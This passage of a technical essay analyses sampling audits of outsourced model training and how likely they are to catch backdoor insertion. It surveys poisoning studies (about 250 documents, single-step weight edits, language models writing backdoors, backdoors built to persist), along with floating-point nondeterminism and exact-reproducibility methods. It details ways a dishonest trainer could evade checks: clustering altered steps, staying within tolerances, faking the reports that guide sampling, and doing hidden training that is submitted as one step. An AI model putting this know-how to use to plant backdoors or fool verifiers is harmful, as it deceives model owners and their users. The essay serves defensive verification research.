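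Election auditors can calculate the minimum number of precincts a cheat would have to tamper with to change the result. Suppose the winner's margin is 1% in a county with 400 equal precincts, and a cheat would not dare to change more than 20% of the votes in any one of them. Moving a vote from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two, so the cheat would need to tamper with at least ten precincts. Recounting 103 precincts chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one of those ten. The owner of a training run has no comparable way to calculate how many altered steps a backdoor requires, so that number has to come from experiments with attacks.

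Researchers in distributed computing studied spot-checks long before anyone applied them to training. In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, Golle and Mironov (2001) proposed schemes with very little overhead to stop paid participants on the internet from claiming credit for work they had not done. *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* compares spot-checks with voting, in which several volunteers do the same task. Voting reduces errors exponentially as the number of copies grows, but it at least doubles the work and works poorly when there are many saboteurs. Spot-checks add only a fraction of the original time, and the error rate falls in inverse proportion to the amount of work to be done.

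Sampling works better in both settings than it does against backdoors. Someone who wants to be paid for work they haven't done has to skip a lot of it to make cheating worthwhile, so d is large. A volunteer project can also often tolerate a few wrong results, whereas a backdoor might need only a few altered steps.

### When the verifier re-runs an altered step and misses it

Aslam and colleagues assume that checking a precinct always gives the right answer. A verifier of training runs often cannot, because a small alteration can fall within the tolerance. Let b be the chance that the verifier recognises an altered step once it has re-run it. To catch a given altered step, the verifier has to select it, with probability f, and then recognise it, with probability b. If recognition succeeds or fails independently from step to step, the chance of missing all d is about

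(1 − bf)^d.

Suppose 250 training steps have been tampered with (d = 250) and the verifier re-checks 1.2% of all steps (f = 1.2%). The probability of detection is about 95% if the verifier recognises every tampered step it re-checks. If it recognises only half of them (b = 0.5), the probability drops to 78%, and the verifier would have to double the audit rate to about 2.4% to get back to 95%.

Re-checking more steps cannot always make up for poor recognition, because the verifier can at most re-run every step. With ten altered steps, 95% detection requires bf to be at least about 0.26, where b is the chance of recognising an altered step when it is re-run and f is the share of steps re-run. If b is 0.1, re-running every step gives a detection probability of only 65%. With a single altered step, the detection probability can never exceed b.

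When bf is small, the miss chance is close to e^(−fbd). The product bd is the average number of altered steps that the verifier would recognise if it re-ran them all, so the trainer wants to keep it low. Spreading an attack over twice as many steps, each altered half as much, helps the trainer only if b falls by more than half. A fixed tolerance can cause such a drop abruptly, because alterations just above the tolerance almost always fail the check while those just below it almost always pass.

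Nguyen and colleagues tested the sampling formula on small networks. Their simulated trainer stopped early and fabricated the rest of its record, and the verifier re-ran ten segments of 50 steps each. If a tenth of the run is fabricated, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.9^10, or 35%, on the share of runs that pass. In the tests, 31% to 49% passed, depending on the type of network. With 30% of the run fabricated, the bound is 3%, and 2% to 4% passed. No runs passed when half was fabricated.

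The 49% came from 22 passes in 45 runs of a convolutional network, a common design for images. In 21 of the 22, none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment, so the figure probably reflects bad luck in a small number of trials. In the remaining pass, the verifier drew the segment in which training had stopped but failed to recognise it, because the trainer had honestly computed 35 of its 50 steps. The segment's error was 0.58, on a scale where a wholly fabricated segment scores 1, which was within that verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

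### Checking intervals in place of single steps

When the verifier re-runs whole intervals, the sampling formulas still hold, but N, d and q now count intervals. The chance of detection therefore depends on how many intervals contain an altered step, which the trainer can influence. If the trainer puts all its altered steps in one interval, the detection probability equals the share of intervals that the verifier re-runs, however many steps were altered.

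The chance of detection can vary greatly with how the altered steps are spread across the run. In the attack by Su and colleagues that left overall accuracy almost unchanged, the trainer altered 100 randomly chosen steps out of 10,000 for each target. If the verifier divided that run into 100 intervals of 100 steps, about 63 of them would contain altered steps, and re-checking five intervals chosen at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one altered step. If the trainer had instead altered 100 consecutive steps filling a single interval, the chance would have been 5%.

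Shorter intervals reduce this risk but cost more. Su and colleagues estimated the cost of having a committee of five verifiers check a million-step fine-tuning run, each re-running 5% of the intervals. The table gives their cost figures alongside the probability of detecting 250 consecutive altered steps, assuming that the trainer places these steps in as few intervals as possible and that re-running an affected interval always reveals the alteration.

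| Steps per interval | Intervals containing altered steps | Detection probability | Total computing, relative to an unchecked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | over 99.99% | 16.5 times |
| 100 | 3 | 14% | 1.29 times |
| 500 | 1 | 5% | 1.17 times |
| 2,000 | 1 | 5% | 1.14 times |

In every row, the verifiers re-run about 50,000 steps each. The cost rises steeply for single steps because each one requires fingerprinting, loading and authenticating a checkpoint. Keeping a checkpoint for every step also took about 91 TiB of storage, compared with 46 GiB for one every 2,000 steps. How much the clustering problem matters depends on whether a backdoor planted in one short stretch would survive the rest of the run.

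Some verifiers draw single steps but have to start each re-run from the last saved checkpoint, so they also check a few earlier steps. Xia and colleagues calculated a case with 200 steps, five of them altered, ten draws and a checkpoint every five steps. Checking the earlier steps raised the chance of covering an altered step from 23% to 55%. The improvement comes from re-running more steps. By their estimate, ten draws mean re-running about 28 different steps, or 14% of the run, and a plain 14% audit would detect five altered steps 53% of the time.

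In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the run by layer as well as by step, so that one block might cover four layers of the model over three steps. They do this because the trusted hardware that does the checking has too little memory for a whole large model, but they also point out that smaller blocks give better detection at the same sampling rate. That should hold for an alteration that leaves a mismatch in many blocks, but a doctored batch may leave one in very few. Each block's check takes the values arriving from neighbouring blocks as given, so the mismatch should appear only where the data and labels enter the model. A verifier worried about backdoors would benefit from sampling those blocks more heavily.

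### Choosing the sample when the trainer knows the rule

The verifier should assume that the trainer knows the rule for selecting steps to re-check, even when the draw stays secret. A trainer who needs only one altered step will choose the step least likely to be checked. Because the total number of checks is fixed, the chances of selection average f, the share of steps re-checked, so a rule that gives some steps a chance above f must give others a chance below it. Uniform sampling gives every step a chance of f, which is the highest chance any rule can guarantee for the least protected step.

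Giving each step an equal chance of being checked is not enough, however. Suppose the verifier picks a random starting point among the first 20 steps and then checks every twentieth step. Each step has a 5% chance of selection, as in a uniform 5% audit. But if the trainer spaces its altered steps exactly 20 apart, the verifier checks either all of them or none. A trainer with 250 altered steps then escapes detection 95% of the time, compared with about three times in a million under uniform sampling.

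A safer way to spread the checks is stratified sampling by position, which divides the run into blocks of 20 steps and draws one step at random from each, independently. The chance of missing every altered step is never above (1 − f)^d, wherever the trainer puts the alterations, and it is lower than with uniform sampling when they are bunched together. Any 39 consecutive steps include at least one complete block, so the verifier is certain to draw an altered step if the trainer alters that many in a row. A uniform 5% sample would miss all 39 about 14% of the time.

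Late steps may also merit heavier checking. Jia and colleagues note that models tend to forget a backdoor if later training does not reinforce it, so a trainer has a reason to insert one near the end. They add that the end is hard to target in their scheme because the trainer does not know how many stretches the run will have. That protection disappears if the owner publishes the number of steps in advance, as the protocol of Su and colleagues requires.

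Checking late steps more heavily makes early alterations harder to detect. Suppose a verifier can check 5,000 steps of a 100,000-step run and uses half of those checks on the last 10,000 steps. An altered step in that last tenth then has a 25% chance of selection, five times the uniform rate. Each earlier step has only a 2.8% chance, so if the trainer alters 50 of them, the chance of detection falls from 92% under uniform sampling to 76%. This trade-off is worth making if early alterations fade during training, but not if they last.

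Xia and colleagues' system chooses which steps to re-check by ranking them by how unusual the reported changes in loss (the model's error) and in the weights are. It takes about four fifths of the sample from the top 15%. They tested it on 200-step fine-tuning runs of a model with 7 billion parameters, each with five altered steps. When the trainer had quadrupled the learning rate in those steps, three of the five ranked in the top 15% every time, and 19 draws were enough for a 90% chance of selecting at least one altered step, compared with 74 under uniform sampling.

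The method did much worse when the trainer had skipped the weight updates. In two of three runs, none of the five altered steps ranked in the top 15%, and the guided sample needed 92 draws. With ten draws, the chance of selecting an altered step in those runs was 5%, compared with 23% for uniform sampling. On a smaller model, audits planned for the two learning-rate attacks took 49% and 67% less time than uniform ones, but the audit planned for skipped updates took 38% more. Xia and colleagues set these sample sizes knowing which steps they had altered, which a real verifier would not know.

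A trainer planting a backdoor can also deliberately keep the altered steps out of the top group, because it writes the reports that determine the ranking. When Xia and colleagues replaced the reported values at the altered steps with smooth ones, all five steps dropped out of the top group and the number of draws required rose to 92. A false report would fail a re-run, but the verifier is now less likely to re-run that step. With a budget of four draws or fewer, rounding assigns every draw to the top group, so a trainer whose altered steps all fall outside it has no chance of being detected.

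To use clues of this kind without giving up the guarantee, the verifier can first draw a uniform sample large enough for the detection probability it wants, then check additional steps wherever the reports or the run's schedule look suspicious. The trainer may be able to make the extra checks useless, but it cannot reduce any step's chance of selection below the uniform rate.

### A blind spot shared by every check

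The formula (1 − bf)^d assumes that recognition errors are independent between steps, so each altered step the verifier re-runs gives it a new chance to notice an alteration. But the verifier normally applies the same comparison, with the same tolerance, to every sampled step, so an alteration that passes once may pass every time.

In the earlier example, with 250 altered steps, an audit rate of 1.2% and b = 0.5, the chance of detection is 78% if each altered step that is re-run has a separate 50% chance of being recognised. If the check instead always recognises half of all kinds of attack and never recognises the other half, the average is still 0.5, but the chance of detection falls to about 48%. Raising the audit rate to 100% makes detection practically certain in the first case, but only 50% likely in the second.

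More generally, if s is the chance that the attack lies in a blind spot and the check recognises everything else, the miss chance is

s + (1 − s)(1 − f)^d.

Checking more steps shrinks only the second term, so if s is 2%, detection cannot exceed 98% at any audit rate. Even this may be optimistic, because it assumes the trainer picks the attack at random. A trainer who knows the check will look for an attack it misses, and if a useful one exists, s is effectively 1.

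Errors of this kind arise easily. Nguyen and colleagues set each verifier's tolerance from a single reference run, and for convolutional networks the result varied from 0.05 to 0.84. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.84 would accept every segment it drew, even if each segment's committed end was off by most of the distance the weights had moved. Election auditors have a similar problem. Aslam and colleagues cite recounts in New Hampshire in which hand and machine counts typically differed by 0.5% to 1%, so fraud of about that size might look normal in every precinct.

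Su and colleagues measured how far a trainer could alter a model without failing verification. Their simulated trainer tried to change a language model's answers to 100 chosen inputs by adding as much of the malicious gradient as the check would accept. One of the checks compared the weights at the end of an interval with those from an honest re-run and accepted any distance within the range seen in honest training. Honest runs drift further apart over longer intervals, so the tolerance has to grow with the interval. None of the 100 attacks worked with intervals of one step, but 31% succeeded at 400 steps and all of them did at 2,000. The inputs were easy targets because they were the ones on which the model was least sure of its answer. The trainer kept every alteration within the tolerance, so a verifier using this check could have re-run the entire training without rejecting anything.

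Changing the comparison method helped where more sampling could not. Su and colleagues compared gradients coordinate by coordinate instead of measuring a single overall distance between weights. The trainer could still add a very small malicious component, but none of the 100 attacks succeeded at any interval length tested.

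## How few altered steps can leave a backdoor

Most attack experiments report how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs, but the detection formula uses d, the number of altered steps. An altered step may contain one poisoned example or a whole batch of them, so the owner has to convert the number of examples into a number of steps.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining (the long first phase, in which a language model learns from general text) assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make backdoors harder to plant as datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models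 trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget. The other half, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice that amount. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data and ran every combination with three random seeds.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise above 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model,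 yet the same 250 documents were enough. They contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smaller model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the number of clean ones. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, and the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, again with datasets of 1,000 to 100,000. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a threshold of about 50 for models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, even though the response in each poisoned example was only the word "Sure", with no harmful content.

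If the number of poisoned examples stays constant as runs get longer, the number of altered steps can also stay constant, and therefore so can the audit rate the owner needs.

The number of poisoned examples needed varies from one backdoor to another. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports 91% success from 90 poisoned examples when the trigger was the length of the input. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a backdoor with a fixed trigger sentence in a 7-billion-parameter model began working abruptly between 640 and 832 examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder backdoor, in which a model that operates a computer's command line runs the attacker's program when it sees the trigger. They put 2,500 poisoned documents into the pretraining data and then gave the model normal clean training as an agent. The model ran the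 program on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one crude backdoor, measured at the end of pretraining.

### From documents to training steps

When 250 documents are scattered through a run of 100,000 steps, nearly all of them land in different batches, so about 250 steps are altered. Auditing 1.2% of the steps then gives a 95% chance of detection.

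This calculation assumes that the check recognises a single bad document in a batch. In one set of experiments by Souly and colleagues, a batch held 1,024 sequences. If the check recognised the bad document only a tenth of the time, the owner would have to re-check about 12% of the steps. The calculation also assumes that the poison is scattered across many batches. An outsider who slips documents into a dataset has little control over where they end up, but a dishonest trainer assembles the batches and can put all the poison into a few of them.

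Souly and colleagues tested the effect of concentrating poisoned examples in fewer training steps on Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints and optimiser states. They resumed training from the halfway point, adding poisoned data to implant a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in a batch, and used poisoned batches at every step, every second step or every fifth. When each poisoned batch contained a larger share of poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total to be equally successful. The researchers guess that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, so packing many examples into one step wastes some of them, but they leave this for others to test.

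A trainer can generate as many poisoned examples as it likes, so wasting them matters less to it than to an outsider with a limited supply. It wants to alter as few steps as possible, and denser batches did slightly better by that measure. When the researchers filled entire batches with poison, the attack reached a high success rate after four batches, regardless of whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. An audit of 1.2% of steps would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of those four.

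In the GPT-3.5 experiment, each batch contained one example and the model saw each example once, so the 50 to 90 poisoned examples were 50 to 90 altered training steps. With a learning rate 16 times higher, the number of poisoned examples needed for the backdoor to pass an 80% success rate fell from 90 to 20. Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate for the whole run, but a dishonest trainer could raise it only in the altered steps.

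The table converts these counts into audit rates, assuming that the verifier recognises every altered step it re-runs. The last row covers the direct edits described below.

| How the backdoor gets in | Altered steps | Audit rate for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents, one per batch (pretraining) | 250 | 1.2% |
| Single-example batches (GPT-3.5 fine-tuning) | 50 to 90 | 3.3% to 5.8% |
| The same, with a learning rate 16 times higher | 20 | 14% |
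| Batches made up entirely of poison (Pythia-6.9B) | 4 | 53% |
| Direct change to the weights | 1 | 95% |

### Whether one update is enough

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing a single update in *Pots*, a paper on Proof-of-Training-Steps, which checks training one step at a time. They poisoned between 10% and 75% of a batch and measured the effect on four language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. One backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests that contained the trigger. With 10% of the batch poisoned, it worked 56% of the time in Llama-3.2-1B, 43% in Falcon3-1B, and 16% and 25% in two sizes of Qwen2.5. The Llama figure varied by about 31 points either way between runs.

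Heavier poisoning raised the success rate, but it also made the models refuse requests without the trigger. With 75% poison, the Llama model refused 89% of requests with the trigger and 80% of those without it, which an owner would notice immediately. A second backdoor, meant to make the models answer dangerous requests, barely depended on its trigger. With 10% poison, the Llama model complied with 18% of requests with the trigger and 15% of those without it.

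It is unclear whether these figures follow a single update. The researchers describe assessing the attack "during one-step updates", but they do not report how many steps preceded each measurement, and the training sets held 400 or 500 examples. A single update could explain the figures. The researchers trained the models with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. On the first step after a fresh start, AdamW has no history, so it moves nearly every weight by about the full learning rate, however small the gradient. The figures are suggestive, but they do not prove that one poisoned batch is enough.

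A formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their pretraining results offers another hint. Success is approximately

0.0047^(0.37^k),

which gives 14% for k = 1, 48% for k = 2 and 90% for k = 4. The paper defines k as the number of poisoned examples. That would make four examples enough, which is hard to square with the other results, whereas four fully poisoned batches fit well. If k does count batches, a single one would leave a weak backdoor that works about one time in seven.

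In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that one poisoned example is enough, with high probability, to give a linear classifier a backdoor that works on every input. They extend the result to simple layered networks. The attacker does not need to see the clean data, only to know facts such as the number of examples and how large their values can get.

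The attack puts the poisoned example in a random direction, which in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to all the clean data, and makes it large enough to affect training. In the worst case its size has to grow in proportion to the number of clean examples, though the researchers found that much smaller values worked on real datasets. They did not try to hide the example from filters. The theorem for linear classifiers describes the model at the end of training, after the example may have contributed to many updates, so it does not limit the number of altered steps. It also does not cover language models.

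Even if a model needs several successive updates on poisoned data, a trainer can make them all within one declared step. Seddik and colleagues simulated a trainer that reported one step to the verifier after secretly taking up to three more on poisoned batches. This left a much larger mismatch than a single poisoned step, but the verifier still had only one declared step to find.

At any scale, a trainer can copy the model, train the copy on poisoned data for as many steps as the backdoor needs, and submit the copy's weights as the result of one ordinary step. It can then follow the specification for the rest of the run. A single altered step (d = 1) can therefore leave any backdoor that training can produce, provided that the verifier does not re-run that step and later training does not erase the backdoor.

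### Writing the backdoor into the weights

A trainer can also plant a backdoor without poisoned training. *BadEdit* (2024) showed how to do this in language models by editing their weights directly, with a small amount of data and computing. Such methods needed a person with some expertise to choose which layer to change and how, but by late 2026 general-purpose language models could make those choices.

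In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five such models the weights of a small network and a plain-language description of the backdoor to insert. The models could not run the network, compute gradients or see any examples from the network's task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three networks tested. One was a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that sorts news articles by topic. After the edit, it labelled all 1,710 non-sports test articles as sports when the word "flag" followed the text. The edit changed 0.02% of its weights and lowered its accuracy on ordinary articles from 94.79% to 94.50%. In a much smaller network that reads handwritten digits, changing six weights was enough to insert the backdoor.

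In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model edit three language models and test its changes as it went. The edited models had 0.8 to 3 billion parameters and judged whether a review was positive. The backdoor turned positive verdicts negative when a section sign stood in one particular place, and was supposed to stay inactive when the sign appeared elsewhere. Over 18 attempts, the backdoor worked 99.2% of the time on average, and the models' general abilities stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. An attempt took about 16 minutes and cost $1.74. The smallest edit changed 6,144 weights, or 0.0005% of the model.

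Both experiments used small models and simple backdoors that flip a label, and neither trained the model further after the edit. If a trainer makes the edit in the last step of a run, no further training follows it either.

### Whether later clean training erases the backdoor

One argument against worrying about a few altered steps is that thousands of honest ones usually follow. Jia and colleagues relied on this when they suggested that a trainer would prefer to tamper near the end of training. There is good evidence that backdoors fade. Souly and colleagues continued training their German-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor's success rate fell slowly. How slowly depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but three mixtures were too few for them to identify a pattern.

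In a separate test, Pythia trained on five fully poisoned batches at step 142,000 and then on 995 clean ones to complete the normal run. The backdoor's success declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling removed about the same amount, and the backdoor was still somewhat effective at the end. The clean steps also helped the attacker by making accidental discovery less likely. Straight after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped doing so.

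Longer clean training can weaken a backdoor further. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success rate down to almost zero. In Pythia, another 250 updates on German questions with English answers nearly removed the German-switching backdoor. But those updates targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, and an owner who does not know what the backdoor does cannot design such training.

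Other backdoors last longer. Hu and colleagues pretrained models on data that was 0.1% poison, then put them through clean fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. Afterwards, when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of triggered prompts, compared with 52% for the 1.7-billion model and 13% for the 0.6-billion one. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. If the trend with size continues, owners of large models can rely less on backdoors fading than the small-model experiments suggest.

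The learning rate of later training can also affect whether a backdoor survives. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model that reasons in internal numbers instead of words. After 25 passes through clean data at low learning rates, the backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time. At a higher learning rate, it worked 0% to 69% of the time, depending on another training setting.

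An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive further training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in coding agents of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. A certain comment in a program made the agent upload a file of passwords to the attacker. The backdoor worked every time at first, but after 3,000 clean fine-tuning updates it worked on only 8%, 20% and 7% of triggered inputs, respectively. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks then barely changed those rates.

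Whether a clean update weakens a backdoor depends on how the two gradients line up. If L is the model's error on the backdoor task, a clean update with learning rate η changes it to about

L − η · (g_clean · g_backdoor),

where the product in brackets is positive when the clean and backdoor gradients point in similar directions. The clean update then reinforces the backdoor. When they point in opposite directions, it erodes it. Zhan and colleagues used this to prepare the model before handing it over, strengthening the backdoor and bringing its gradient closer to that of normal training. In the 7-billion model, success after fine-tuning rose from 20% to 74%, and it stood at 76% after reinforcement learning. In the 30-billion model it rose from 7% to 37%.

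Their attacker did not have the data the developer would later train on. A dishonest trainer in an outsourced run has the owner's data and knows the order of every remaining batch, so it could probably do better.

Clean training can even activate a planted behaviour. *Watch your steps* (2025) presents an attack that simulates a user's future fine-tuning while planting the behaviour. The model appears harmless on delivery but misbehaves after the user fine-tunes it on harmless data.

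An owner therefore can't rely much on backdoors fading. Fading works against an attacker who poisons early and does nothing to make the backdoor last, but a trainer can poison late and make the backdoor persist. Many runs reduce the learning rate to almost zero by the end, and Souly and colleagues found that poison added at that point had little effect. However, a trainer that alters the step itself can get around this by ignoring the declared learning rate or editing the weights. Checking the last steps more heavily makes sense, but the evidence on persistence is a reason not to check earlier steps less often to make room for it.

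### Planning for one altered step

Planning for a single altered step would mean re-checking nearly the whole run, which defeats the purpose of a partial check. In the experiments, every measured attack that used ordinary training and had a clear step count needed at least four altered steps, and most needed dozens or hundreds. A larger d, such as 50 or 250, may be reasonable if the owner fears a particular kind of cheating, such as a trainer's employee slipping documents into the data.

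Those numbers describe what a model needs to learn a backdoor from ordinary updates. They don't limit a trainer who controls the machines, because that trainer can train the backdoor elsewhere, insert the result, and choose how many steps to alter. An owner who re-checks 1.2% of steps has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 250 separately poisoned batches, but only a 1.2% chance of catching a single edited step.

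The best objection to planning for one altered step is that making the whole change in one step may make it conspicuous. If a test that takes little compute could flag unusually large changes at every step, the trainer would have to spread the backdoor over more steps, and d would rise. This could be hard, because the weight edits by Liu and colleagues shifted the overall size of the weights by less than 1%. To help, the test would have to distinguish a change that small from the normal movement of the weights during training.

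## Telling an altered step from ordinary numerical differences

Even with the same checkpoint, batch and seed, an honest re-run of a training step on ordinary hardware often doesn't reproduce the original weights exactly, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that the trainer altered the step. The verifier can either remove these numerical differences, so that any mismatch does prove an alteration, or accept differences up to a tolerance. If the verifier allows a tolerance, a dishonest trainer can try to keep its changes within it.

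### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after nearly every operation. The order of a sum can therefore change its result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three 16-bit numbers, 65,504, −65,504 and 1:

(65,504 + (−65,504)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + ((−65,504) + 1) = 65,504 + (−65,504) = 0

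In the second line, the bracket should come to −65,503. But 16-bit numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the computer rounds the result back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

A training step contains a huge number of sums. GPUs, the chips that do most training, split each long sum among many small processors, and how they split it varies by GPU model. Badash and colleagues found that one generation of Nvidia chips (Ampere) adds 16 products in two stages, while a later one (Hopper) adds them all in one stage and keeps an extra bit of precision. When they multiplied the same two lists of four numbers on two GPUs, an L40S returned 0 and an A100 returned 0.0020.

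The number of GPUs also affects the result, because each GPU adds up its own share before the shares are combined. Even a single GPU can give different results when it repeats the same computation. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DASH* that the fastest programs for attention, a central operation in language models, let each processor add its contribution to the gradient as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition varies from run to run.

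*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several sources of numerical differences besides the order of sums. Some programs round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs replace the tiniest numbers with zero, while Nvidia's normally keep them. Chips can also turn the same seed into different random numbers. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) found that five types of GPU generated the same random numbers only when they drew at most 40,960 at a time. A specification therefore has to fix the random number generator as well as the seed.

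These effects add up over a run. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in such details produce meaningfully different models. These models are still much closer to each other than models from runs that differ in substance. When Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of models on different GPUs, the distance between the final weights averaged 1.1, compared with 133 for pairs trained on the same data in a different order.

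Within a single step, a poisoned example should usually cause a much larger difference than rounding. Replacing one of the 1,024 examples in a batch changes the average gradient by 1/1,024 of the difference between the two examples' gradients. One rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes a number by less than a ten-millionth of its size. The margin is narrower in 16-bit arithmetic, where each rounding is thousands of times coarser. It also shrinks over many steps, because small differences in the weights change later gradients and honest runs drift further apart.

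### Making the re-run match exactly

Srivastava and colleagues got matching results from different GPUs by having the trainer record how it rounded. The trainer and verifier both compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round the output of each layer to 32 bits. Hardware differences first appear in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them. Rounding alone fails when the two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. If both sides rounded to whole numbers, for example, the trainer's 2.4999 would become 2 and the verifier's 2.5001 would become 3, and without the record the runs would diverge from there.

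To prevent this, the trainer logs "down" for that value, and the verifier rounds down too. But the trainer can't log a direction for every value. If its result is 2.9999, it rounds up to 3, and a verifier who had 3.0001 and also rounded up would get 4. So when a result is already close to the number it rounds to, the trainer logs "ignore" and the verifier rounds normally.

With this log, every pairing of three types of Nvidia GPU reproduced two whole runs exactly. One run trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and the other fine-tuned GPT-2. Rounding without the log did not reproduce the runs exactly. The method took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the verifier 1.3 to 1.7 times as long, as training without rounding or logging. Srivastava and colleagues also count the slower high-precision arithmetic as a drawback.

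The log took up 20 MB per step for GPT-2 and 96 MB per step for ResNet-50, so the full ResNet-50 run of about 78,000 steps would produce about 7.5 terabytes. The verifier needed only 20 to 25 of the logged decisions per step, but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones it will need.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some choice over the final model. If n values lie close enough to a boundary to round either way, the trainer can pick among 2^n versions. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because every version comes from the declared data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work. Their argument also requires the verifier to follow a logged direction only when its own value is close to a boundary, since otherwise the trainer could slightly change any value it chose.

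When honest runs match exactly, the verifier only has to compare fingerprints. It never rejects an honest step, and it detects any alteration that changed the result of the interval it re-ran, so b is 1 in the formula (1 − bf)^d. It also needs no tolerance, which would otherwise have to grow with the length of the interval.

### What exact repeatability costs in 2026

Verification overhead depends mainly on how much the verifier's machines may differ from the trainer's. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where the same machine gives the same result every time, from reproducibility, where different kinds of hardware give the same result.

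Deterministic training now adds fairly little overhead. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite an overhead of 2% for Megatron Core, Nvidia's software for training large models, if the verifier uses exactly the same configuration. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built deterministic programs for its large models with "minimal performance overhead", according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Determinism can still slow individual operations considerably. Qiang and colleagues report that, in a widely used program, computing the gradients of attention in a fixed order reduced the speed of that computation by up to 37.9%. They made the fixed-order version up to 1.28 times faster by rearranging the work.

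Exact agreement between chips from different manufacturers is harder, because they round intermediate results differently even when they add in the same order. Rhyner and colleagues avoid this problem by using sums that need no rounding. If every partial sum fits into the 24 significant bits that the chip keeps, each addition is exact and the order makes no difference. Their method is for training with 4-bit numbers, which are so short that 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication results they examined met this condition. The system checks the condition as it runs and switches to slower exact arithmetic when it can't confirm that the condition holds. In a 200-step test, an 8-billion-parameter model had identical weights and optimiser state on AMD and Nvidia chips.

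Donaghy and colleagues support the widest range of hardware. Their library adds numbers in the same order on every chip. Where chips differ, it follows the least capable one, so it sets the tiniest numbers to zero on all of them. They used it to train a 1.61-billion-parameter language model on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Anyone can repeat a step of that run on a single Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and get the same bits. At the training speed they report, one H100 would take about 15 minutes per step.

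| Method | Hardware on which results match exactly | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic mode of Megatron Core | The same configuration | 2% more time |
| Recorded rounding decisions | Three types of Nvidia GPU | 20% to 40% more time for the trainer, plus large logs |
| Exact sums in 4-bit training | AMD and Nvidia GPUs | 11.8% to 60.5% more time on larger inputs |
| One fixed order on all hardware | Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors, Apple chips | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |

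The baselines differ, so the table gives only a rough ranking. The last row compares 8-bit training with ordinary 16-bit training. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same library was 12.2 times slower than standard software on one eight-GPU machine.

This overhead applies to every training step, including those that nobody re-checks. A run slowed fivefold costs the owner about as much as five ordinary runs. If the verifier can rent the same type of GPU in the same arrangement and install the same software, deterministic mode allows an equally strict comparison with an overhead of a few per cent. That should often be possible with a single cloud provider, but not in a network of mixed machines.

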